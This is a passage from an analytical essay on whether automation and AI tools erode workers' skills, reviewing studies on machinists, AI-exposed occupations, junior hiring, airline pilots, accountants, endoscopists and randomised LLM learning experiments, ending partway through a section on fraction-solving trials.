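Braverman traced the idea to Frederick Taylor, an engineer who began experiments at the Midvale Steel Company in 1880. A machinist shaping metal on a lathe had to make choices such as the cutting tool, the speed and the depth of the cut. Taylor spent 26 years testing twelve such variables and turned the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the tests instead of their own judgement. They were still using lathes, so this kind of deskilling didn't depend on automation.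 Braverman thought later machines let managers do mechanically what Taylor had done with rules and supervision.

Braverman didn't think machines had to have this effect. He believed that a small group of workers with engineering knowledge could run a highly automated factory and share the routine tasks among themselves. He thought this rarely happened because employers wanted cheap, controllable labour. His theory is therefore mainly about what employers choose, and a factory whose operators write their own programs is evidence against it.

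### Bright's hump

Braverman relied heavily on James Bright of Harvard Business School, whose 1958 study covered 13 highly automated production systems, including an engine plant, a bakery and an oil refinery. Bright sorted machinery into 17 levels, from the bare hand to machines that correct their own work as they go. He concluded that the skill required of operators rises over the first four levels and then falls, a curve he called a "hump".

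A metalworker with a file needs dexterity. A power tool guided by hand requires more skill, because the worker also has to know how to adjust and direct it. At the next levels of mechanization, the machine guides the tool, and the operator mostly starts it, feeds it and inspects the results. At the highest levels, the machine also makes its own corrections, so the operator does little except watch.

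By this scheme, an excavator worked with levers requires close to the most skill. Automatic grade control is more automated and requires much less, at least for the part of the job it covers.

Bright found that automation increased plants' need for skilled repairers less than he had expected. Many people had expected an increase large enough to make up for the operators' loss. One plant had 700 maintenance workers, 80 of them electricians, but its engineer needed only three or four competent electronics repairers per shift.

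The hump summarises Bright's judgement and is not a measurement. He called it a "suggested average experience" and acknowledged that more complex equipment sometimes required more knowledge. The hump also covers only operators, not the people who design and program the machines.

Forestry harvesters do most of the physical work, but their operators still have a lot to learn. New operators typically need many months of practice to reach full productivity. Felling with a chainsaw also takes time to learn well, so this doesn't show that operating a harvester takes more skill.

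### From hands to programs

Numerical control is a good test of both theories because it automated the decisions that Taylor had tried to take over. A machinist using an ordinary machine tool reads a drawing, sets up the metal and guides the cut. With numerical control, someone works out the cuts in advance and writes them as coded instructions, originally on punched paper tape. A control unit reads the instructions and moves the tool. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a prototype in 1952 with US Air Force funding. By 1968, at most 1% of the machine tools in industrial use had numerical control, but 20% of new ones did.

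According to Braverman, employers used numerical control to divide the machinist's job into three cheaper ones. A programmer planned the cuts, a typist punched the tape, and an operator looked after the machine. The typist could learn the job in a few days and earned little more than half a machinist's pay. Braverman saw no practical reason for the split, since machinists already knew most of what a programmer needed. He conceded that skilled machinists often got the programming jobs at first, but thought that employers were increasingly giving them to graduates of technical colleges, who cost less. His evidence came largely from trade journals, advertisements and engineering textbooks, which are better evidence of what sellers promised than of what happened in most workshops.

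The historian Noble, in *Forces of Production*, went further and argued that the technology itself reflected a struggle over control. In Noble's account, equally promising methods lost out because they left control of production with skilled workers instead of managers or programmers. One alternative was record-playback, which EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, describes as a method in which the machine records a worker's movements and then repeats them, so the skill still starts with the machinist.

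Numerical control also had a technical advantage. Braverman himself noted that complex curved surfaces, which mattered to the Air Force, were slow and difficult to cut when the machinist had to calculate along the way, but relatively easy to code in advance. Recording a machinist's movements would not have solved that problem. Managers may well have wanted both more control and better aircraft parts, and the choice of technology alone can't show which mattered more.

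Critics also questioned how typical Noble's cases were. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows both doubted that numerical control generally deskilled people. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, agreed that large aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting. But he estimated that such firms had fewer than 10% of the installed machines, and thought that the typical user was a job shop, a small workshop that makes parts to order. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but found Noble's claim that deskilling was almost inevitable much less persuasive. Kuttner was in the business, so he had reason to be optimistic, but his distinction between large firms and small workshops is important.

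In the early 1980s, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) visited firms that used programmable machines. It found that operating a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than operating a conventional one, but that maintenance had become more challenging. The finding about operators supports Braverman, and the finding about maintenance fits Bright's expectation less well, though a few visits can't show what was typical.

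### Thirty years of machining jobs

*Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills* (Keefe, 1991) used wage surveys of American machinery manufacturers to trace the skill levels of 57 machining jobs. Over 30 years in which numerical control spread, the average skill level fell by about 1% or did not change significantly, depending on the measure of skill. The average should have fallen much further if numerical control had destroyed the machinist's craft across the industry.

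*How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2006) found that skill requirements for machine operators had risen. It surveyed 212 American plants that make valves. Most already had computer numerically controlled (CNC) machines, which operators control by entering commands into the machine's software. Plants reported whether each of five skills had become more or less important for operators between 1997 and 2002. The last column below compares plants that bought a new CNC machine in those years with plants that didn't, adjusting for size, age, unionisation and other new technology.

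| Skill | Plants where it became more important | Difference if the plant bought a CNC machine |
|---|---|---|
| Computer skills | 71% | +14 points |
| Problem-solving | 68% | +14 points |
| Mathematics | 57% | +12 points (not significant) |
| Programming | 53% | +28 points |
| Engineering knowledge | 52% | +19 points |

The differences for computer skills and problem-solving are also uncertain, as they are significant only at the 10% level. The result for programming is much clearer, and it is consistent with what operators do. Before a production run, an operator enters the program, makes a test part, finds what is wrong with it and corrects the program. Newer machines made this easier, and the median time to set up a plant's main product fell from three hours to one and a half. But the machines also let plants make more customised valves, which meant more new programs to test and correct.

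### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement is due to differences in who wrote the machines' programs. In Braverman's factories and Noble's aerospace firms, an office wrote them, and the operator only loaded and watched the machine. In many valve plants, the operator at least helped to write and correct them. The machine took over the cutting in both cases, and whether the operator's job got simpler or more complex depended on whom the employer chose to do the programming.

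The studies also measured different skills. Bartel and colleagues asked about mathematics, computers, programming, problem-solving and engineering, but not about the feel for a cutting tool that a machinist develops over years at a lathe. Managers told them the new machines had reduced the need for routine machining skills, so a survey that asked only about hand skills might have found deskilling in the same plants.

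A study's findings also depend on whether it covers all jobs or only the surviving ones. Plants that bought a new CNC machine gained an average of one CNC operator and lost 14 other production workers. The remaining operators needed more skill, but a study of what operators now need to know leaves out the people who left.

An average can hide such losses. Suppose a workshop employs 10 machinists whose jobs rate 8 for skill and 30 operators whose jobs rate 4, for an average of 5. If new machines reduce the workforce to 5 machinists and 10 operators, the average rises to 5.3, although half of the skilled jobs have gone. Keefe's nearly flat average could therefore hide a large change in how many people had skilled work. It could also miss changes in the content of a job that kept its title and rating.

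*Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2019) examined the whole range of manufacturing jobs and found substantial deskilling among production workers since the 1950s. Kunst argued that economists had overlooked this because they usually compared production workers with white-collar staff and ignored differences among production workers. Automation had reduced the demand for skilled craftsmen around the world, leaving fewer jobs in which people with little formal education could learn a valuable skill. This is close to never-skilling, since people can't learn a craft at work if the jobs that taught it no longer exist.

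The studies also cover different changes. Keefe's three decades include the move from hand-guided machines to numerical control, while the valve plants were mostly replacing old CNC machines with better ones. Bright's hump would predict that these better machines would reduce operators' skills further, but the valve plants reported the opposite. The evidence on machinists therefore doesn't support a general rule that automation deskills the jobs that remain, but it gives good reason to worry about the number of skilled jobs and about who gets to do the planning.

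### What AI-exposed jobs require

Economists have now asked similar questions about AI. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) uses O*NET, a US database of what occupations require, based on surveys of workers. It covers about 120 capabilities, divided into abilities (lasting attributes such as deductive reasoning or stamina), skills (developed capacities such as active listening) and knowledge (subjects such as chemistry). Each capability has one score for its importance in an occupation and another for the proficiency the occupation requires. Cantarella and colleagues multiplied the two scores and calculated how much the product changed between 2011 and 2025.

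They measured exposure to AI in two ways. The first used scores for 2023–2025 on 383 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. A language program compared each benchmark's description with O*NET's definition of each capability, and they gave each capability the scores of the benchmarks it resembled. The second measure, AI Topics, counted AI-related news items and publications from 2011 onwards that matched each capability, so it reflects attention to AI as much as AI's abilities.

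The two measures of exposure correlate only weakly across capabilities (0.24). Deductive reasoning scores highest on the benchmark measure, while stamina scores highest on AI Topics, a result Cantarella and colleagues attribute to interest in robots. Chemistry is among the least exposed capabilities on the benchmark measure, although LLMs can answer chemistry questions, so the text matching seems to have missed some of what LLMs can do. The measures correlate much more strongly across occupations (0.79), and mathematicians are the most exposed on both.

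The results point in opposite directions depending on the comparison. The table shows the percentage-point change in requirements associated with a 0.25-point increase in exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. Its two halves use different scales, so the signs of the changes are easier to compare than their sizes.

| | Capabilities within a job: benchmarks | Capabilities within a job: AI Topics | Whole jobs: benchmarks | Whole jobs: AI Topics |
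|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capabilities | +0.5 | +0.4 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Abilities | +0.5 | +0.4 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Skills | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.9 (not significant) | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Knowledge | +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 (not significant) | −2.3 (not significant) |

Within an occupation, requirements rose more for the capabilities most exposed to AI. But total requirements fell more in occupations with more overall exposure, though only the decline in abilities was statistically significant on its own. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that AI makes jobs more specialised, with higher standards for a narrower set of capabilities.

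A less dramatic reading of the same numbers is possible. The first comparison is relative. If the required level of writing in a job fell by one point and that of lifting fell by three, writing would count as having risen with exposure, although the job demanded less of both. Average requirements fell for most capabilities between 2011 and 2025, so some of the apparent increases may be smaller decreases. The second comparison uses a combined score for the whole job, which can fall because the job needs fewer capabilities, as "specialised" implies, or because it needs slightly less of many of them.

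The result within occupations also depends on including the importance scores. When Cantarella and colleagues used the required level alone, the estimate for the benchmark measure fell from 0.020 to 0.008 and was only borderline significant, and the estimate for AI Topics fell almost to zero. The level of skill that jobs required may have changed less than how important people considered those skills.

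The study's timing is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about LLMs. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so more than three-quarters of the study period had passed before most people had used an LLM. O*NET also doesn't update every occupation each year, and where an occupation had no score for 2025, the researchers used its most recent earlier one. Mathematicians and statisticians could have changed how they work in the 2010s for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The study is reasonable evidence that jobs now exposed to AI have been changing in a particular way, but weak evidence that LLMs caused the change.

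### Job requirements and personal ability

None of these studies tested workers' skills. A machinist who moves to a numerically controlled machine may immediately have a less demanding job but can still cut a part by hand. Years later the machinist may have lost that ability, yet the job's rating would be the same. Conversely, a valve plant can report that problem-solving has become more important while its operators are no better at it than before. Plants that bought a new CNC machine were more likely to start technical training, so their operators probably learned something, but the survey didn't measure what.

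The same applies to an analyst who has delegated data cleaning for two years. O*NET may continue to list programming at the same level, because the job still involves code and someone has to be responsible for it. The listing would not show that this analyst can no longer write the code alone.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Hiring data are a little more relevant to never-skilling. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

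That figure is a gap between groups, not a 19% fall. For example, if the number of young workers in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that the number in exposed occupations had fallen from 100 to about 89.

Wladawsky-Berger (2026), describing the 2025 version of the study, reports that entry-level employment fell where people mostly used AI to automate work, but not where they mostly used it to augment work. The jobs with declines included software development and customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in books, which would hurt beginners most because they have had little time to learn anything else.

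Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They treated a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for people to integrate the technology into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment continued to grow. Junior employment fell mainly because hiring slowed, rather than because more people left. This matches the reduced hiring that managers described to Anthropic's interviewers.

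The cause is still in dispute. Even *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, refers to an ongoing debate. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A company that needs to save money often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which hurts young people most. Software companies adopted AI early and were also particularly affected by these events, so comparing AI adopters with other firms doesn't fully separate the effects of AI from those of higher interest rates and pandemic hiring.

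But the gap has kept widening, so a shock in 2022 becomes a less convincing explanation each year. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be only indirect evidence of never-skilling. Some of the young people who did not get a programming job will have learned to program elsewhere, or learned a different trade just as well. Those who were hired may be learning less than earlier beginners did if an LLM does their routine work, as the models of lost apprenticeship suggest, and payroll records would not show this.

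## What experts can still do when their automation is taken away

Researchers rarely have a chance to observe how people manage without automation they have relied on for years, but they have observed this in airline pilots, accountants at a Finnish company, and doctors who search the bowel for early signs of cancer.

### Pilots without their computers

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and a display called the flight director shows the pilot which way to steer. A flight management computer follows the planned route, and an alerting system reports faults. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues switched these systems off in various combinations while 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. A second 747 pilot sat beside them and carried out their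 orders but gave no advice.

A 1971 experiment gave the researchers an idea of what to expect. Pilots learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had forgotten much of what they needed to follow procedures and keep track of their position.

The 747 pilots showed a similar pattern, although they had never stopped flying. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet most of the group still flew well by hand. As they approached the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from 15% of their assigned speeds without either system, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble breaking off a landing and climbing away, which happens fast. In one of the two hand-flying conditions,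 they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

The pilots did much worse at navigation, where only one of the 16 made no significant error. They had to find their way using radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practised. All but one could tune the equipment and all but one reached the beacon, so they still knew how the equipment worked. They had trouble afterwards, when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Seven missed the point at which they should have broken off the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

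The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the alerts that would normally have reported them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off course or altitude, or came close to a stall | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

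Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but they often didn't handle it well. Five pilots didn't look at the other altimeters, which were working, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots whose airlines sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others.

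An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes, except during the faults, whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't available. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their mental skills unless they follow what the computer is doing. That would fit Bainbridge's account of plant operators, but pilots who daydream may just be less careful, with or without a computer.

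The study also did not measure how these pilots performed before they had automation, and it had no comparison group of pilots who never had it. Some of the pilots tested may always have been slow to diagnose a faulty altimeter. The case for skill loss is stronger in navigation, because pilots who once qualified using radio beacons must have been able to navigate with them to a reasonable standard.

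### Do the hands really remember?

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without a flight director, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

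Both results can be true. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being 300 feet off an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured average deviation, so a pilot who wobbled a little more than before would get a worse score without crossing a limit. They also tested about eight times as many people, which makes a small difference easier to detect. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), an earlier test of 30 airline pilots, did find basic instrument flying below the standard required for an airline pilot's licence.

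Automation isn't the only possible cause of the difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots. Both groups fly aircraft with autopilots, but a long-haul crew makes only a few flights a month, so each pilot gets few landings however much the crew uses the autopilot. Airlines also didn't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random. The comparison is good evidence that hand-flying skill fades without practice, but we can't tell from it how much of the lost practice is due to automation.

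Regulators have responded mainly by encouraging practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that urged airlines to promote flying by hand when conditions allow, and its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path recommends giving pilots opportunities to do so. The advice is sensible, but these two studies support it only indirectly, since neither compared crews who were given extra practice with crews who were not.

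The kind of practice probably matters too. A pilot who steers by hand while following the flight director still relies on the computer to work out where to steer, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this maintains instrument-scanning skills. It also doesn't exercise navigation or fault-finding, where their pilots did worst. The researchers recommend practising those skills separately, possibly on computer-based simulators, or getting pilots to monitor the automation more actively. Like Bainbridge, they doubt that people can easily stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

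### Accountants who lost their software

Crowston and Bolici illustrate skill loss with a company whose accountants could no longer carry out one process without their software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed staff at this company, a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees, for their detailed case study, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. For more than a decade the firm had used a specialised program to manage fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings. In 2015 it replaced the program with a general accounting system that left much of this work to the accountants and their spreadsheets.

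A business spreads the cost of a machine over several years, which accountants call depreciation. The work is hard because Finnish rules let the amount in a company's accounts differ from the amount it reports for tax. Someone has to reconcile the two, or the mismatch grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The old program calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms.

Once the program was gone, the accountants several times found that they didn't know how to calculate or report depreciation. For two years, nobody allocated the differences between the two sets of figures to individual assets, because the accountants hadn't known that the program was doing this. They discovered the omission only because the balance sheet didn't add up.

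That also explains why the new system lacked the function. When planning the change, the company asked the accountants what they needed, but they couldn't request a step they didn't know existed. One accountant recalled that somebody had mentioned a "luxury feature" and decided to leave it out, and this turned out to be the allocation function.

The loss had stayed hidden because the old program worked so well. Tax officials and auditors didn't complain about its reports. If the tax office asked about an unusual case, the program had usually printed the answer already. The program came with explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened them. They also paid little attention to training on new tax rules because the supplier would update the program anyway. One accountant said they could trust it to be "doing things right even though you would not always understand everything."

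The accountants were able to recover much of the knowledge, but it took time and money. They studied the regulations and worked backwards from the old program's output. They copied its tax form into Excel and compared their own calculations with its historical figures. They also wrote manuals for one another, took courses run by the chamber of commerce, and paid the old program's supplier for help with the hardest cases. One accountant who had spent most of her time on basic accounting now spent most of it on fixed assets, and wasn't pleased about it. The change frustrated her manager too, but he or she thought the staff had become better at noticing when a figure made no sense.

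The researchers conducted 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had used both systems, and the researchers did not test anyone's accounting skills. One of the three had done the work manually before the old program arrived and had lost some of that ability. Another had always used the program, so her difficulty came from never having learned to do the work without it. A badly planned change of software also caused part of the disruption, and it would have made extra work even for accountants who remembered everything.

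*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same team, uses what appears to be the same case to model how skill loss builds up. As people rely more on the software, they and their organisation become complacent. They pay less attention to what the task involves, put less effort into maintaining their competence and check the output less carefully. Their skill falls, which makes them more dependent on the software. The researchers checked the model with professional accountants, who could judge whether it was plausible, but the main evidence for it is still the experience of one company.

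### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

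Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

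The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Much else changed when the centres introduced AI, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those changes from the effect of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested this increase in workload as a possible alternative explanation. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The study has no data on how long doctors spent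 inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this.

The patients changed too. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, if the share of older patients fell from 55% to 45%, the overall detection rate would drop by about two percentage points even if the doctors performed just as well. The median age of the study's patients fell from 62 to 59, but there were also more men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences, but they couldn't adjust for the reason for the examination in the 37% of patients for whom it was unknown.

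The results for each centre raise another doubt.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI, after its arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Some of that may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But the rate fell at all four centres, so regression to the mean can't easily explain the whole decline unless the three months before AI were unusually good overall.

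With the software switched on, the endoscopists' detection rate was 25.3%. This was lower than their rate before they had any AI, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight points on average. A lower rate even with the software could mean that the new patients had fewer adenomas, that all examinations had become more hurried, or that the doctors had become less attentive whether the software was on or off.

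If attention was the problem, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. Doctors with decades of experience probably wouldn't forget what a polyp looks like in three months, but they could easily get used to seeing a box appear around it.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their study in advance and followed the same 13 endoscopists before AI, with AI and after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team analysed 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025, using a simpler measure, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

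| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after v. before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, their average detection rate stayed above its original level, but three of the doctors with the lowest rates did very few examinations in that last phase, which raised the average. The odds ratio, which takes account of differences between doctors, is almost exactly 1, so there is no clear sign that they had learned anything from using the AI.

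The experienced doctors' detection rate changed little. After using AI, three of the six found polyps less often than before and three found them more often. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside the confidence intervals for both Norwegian groups, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. A smaller loss remains possible, because the interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

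The trial therefore neither supports nor refutes the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is removed, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may mostly have been missing small ones, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed.

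The finding for less experienced doctors is weaker evidence than it looks. Their first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and the trial had no group of beginners who worked without AI throughout, so their scores could have stayed the same because AI kept them from learning (never-skilling). In contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reports that those who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. With so few doctors, though, individual talent could easily matter more than training.

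In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' detection rates without AI also held up, and the best detectors improved. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the danger is that they miss serious ones while using the software, even if their own skill is intact.

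### Which skills go first

The pilots retained their manual flying skills better than their ability to keep track of where they were and decide what to do next. Something similar may be true of the endoscopists, who still reached the far end of the bowel in about 99% of examinations after AI arrived, almost the same rate as before. But the software only helps them look, so they had never stopped practising the manual part of the examination. The pilots are a better test of whether manual skills last longer, because their automation took over both manual and mental tasks.

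The accountants' work has no comparable manual part. They first forgot the steps that the program performed out of view. The pilots at least had a map display in front of them and a duty to check it, whereas the accountants had no reason to think about the allocation function. A company that wants to know what its staff have forgotten could start by listing the steps its software performs without user input.

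The finding about the order in which skills fade is still tentative. It rests mainly on 16 pilots and three accountants, and the endoscopists' results may not reflect skill loss at all. The harm from losing a skill also varies by job. The accountants had months to rebuild theirs, with the old figures to guide them, while a pilot with a false airspeed reading has perhaps a minute to respond.

None of these tools was an LLM. The accounting program followed fixed rules and almost never made a mistake, and the endoscopists' software only marked spots on a screen. LLMs make mistakes more often, which may help a careful analyst retain the knowledge. But an analyst can also ask an LLM to plan the whole analysis, and then no longer does the kind of thinking that the pilots found hardest to do unaided. Trials with LLMs are needed to find out whether that ability fades too.

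## Randomised experiments on skill after using an LLM

The Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas after AI was introduced, but their patients and workload changed at the same time. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning the tool at random. In most experiments with LLMs, everyone works on the same task, one group with an LLM and the other without. The researchers then test everyone without the LLM. If the groups are large enough to be similar at the start, a clear difference in test scores is probably due to the LLM. A lower score in the LLM group suggests never-skilling if the task was new to people, and skill loss only if they could already do it.

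### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of which had to count the seconds while other code ran. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what Trio code does, how to find errors in it and the ideas behind Trio.

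The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. The standardised difference, d, was 0.74. The AI users were not significantly faster, although all 26 finished both programs and four of the 26 others ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which is the kind of difficulty that Bjork considers desirable.

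Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. AI users averaged lower scores at every level of experience, though the least experienced group had only four people. Experience therefore didn't clearly protect people from learning less about a new library. The two groups were also not perfectly matched, since six people in the group without AI had full marks on a preliminary test of this type of programming, compared with three in the AI group.

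Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it heavily: they had it write all the code, gradually came to do so by the second program, or kept asking it to fix their errors. The average quiz score for each of these styles was below 40%. Another twelve asked for explanations along with the code or asked only about concepts, and each of their styles averaged 65% or more. The highest average, 86%, came from only two people, who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. People chose their own style, so the more curious or able engineers may simply have asked more questions.

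The instructions may have encouraged people to delegate, because everyone received a flat $150 and was supposed to finish as fast as possible. An engineer who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to understand it.

Cheating is another problem for experiments of this kind. In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after a warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and reviewed the recordings, a check most online experiments lack.

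### Consultants with an exoskeleton

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a larger trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. The researchers assigned 986 consultants to groups, of whom 573 began the experiment and 487 finished both of their tasks. Most had never coded or knew only the basics. One group had ChatGPT and some training in using it, while the other was trained to use Google and programmers' websites. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which involved writing code to clean data, answering questions about statistics, and predicting football results. ChatGPT could help with these tasks but could not solve them alone.

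Wiles and colleagues measured the consultants' scores against the average of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI. The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. On coding, they came within 14 points of the data scientists' average.

Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did about equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, because it let people do things beyond their own ability only while they used it. The comparison fits the result as long as it doesn't imply that the consultants got weaker. They had little skill in data science to lose, and they did no worse on the questions than the group that never had ChatGPT.

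The trial is also weak evidence that the consultants learned nothing. A five-question test can easily miss a modest gain, and some of the questions had little to do with the tasks, such as one asking for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, stated that people retained little to no knowledge. The current version more cautiously reports no evidence that ChatGPT users knew more than the others.

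The consultants who had used ChatGPT did overestimate it afterwards. Both groups estimated how likely it was to solve each of a set of problems, four of which it could not do. On each of those four, the consultants who had just used it gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher than the other group. This matters for anyone whose job is to check an LLM's work, because overestimating the LLM gives them less reason to look closely.

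Other experiments have also found that people produced better work with AI but were no more or less able without it. Shen and Tamkin cite one by Wu and colleagues in which generative AI improved people's Facebook posts and performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a trial with a board game that uses 64 discs. Players with AI help finished with 27 discs on average, compared with 22 for players without it. In later games without help, the difference was a quarter of a disc, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.1, so the AI help probably had little effect in either direction on how well people played alone.

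### Ten minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 US adults. These come closer to testing an existing skill, because most adults have learned to read and to add fractions. In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had an LLM beside the problems. It already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the LLM, and everyone did three more problems alone.

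People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had LLM earlier | Solved alone: never had it | Skipped: had LLM earlier | Skipped: never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
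| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

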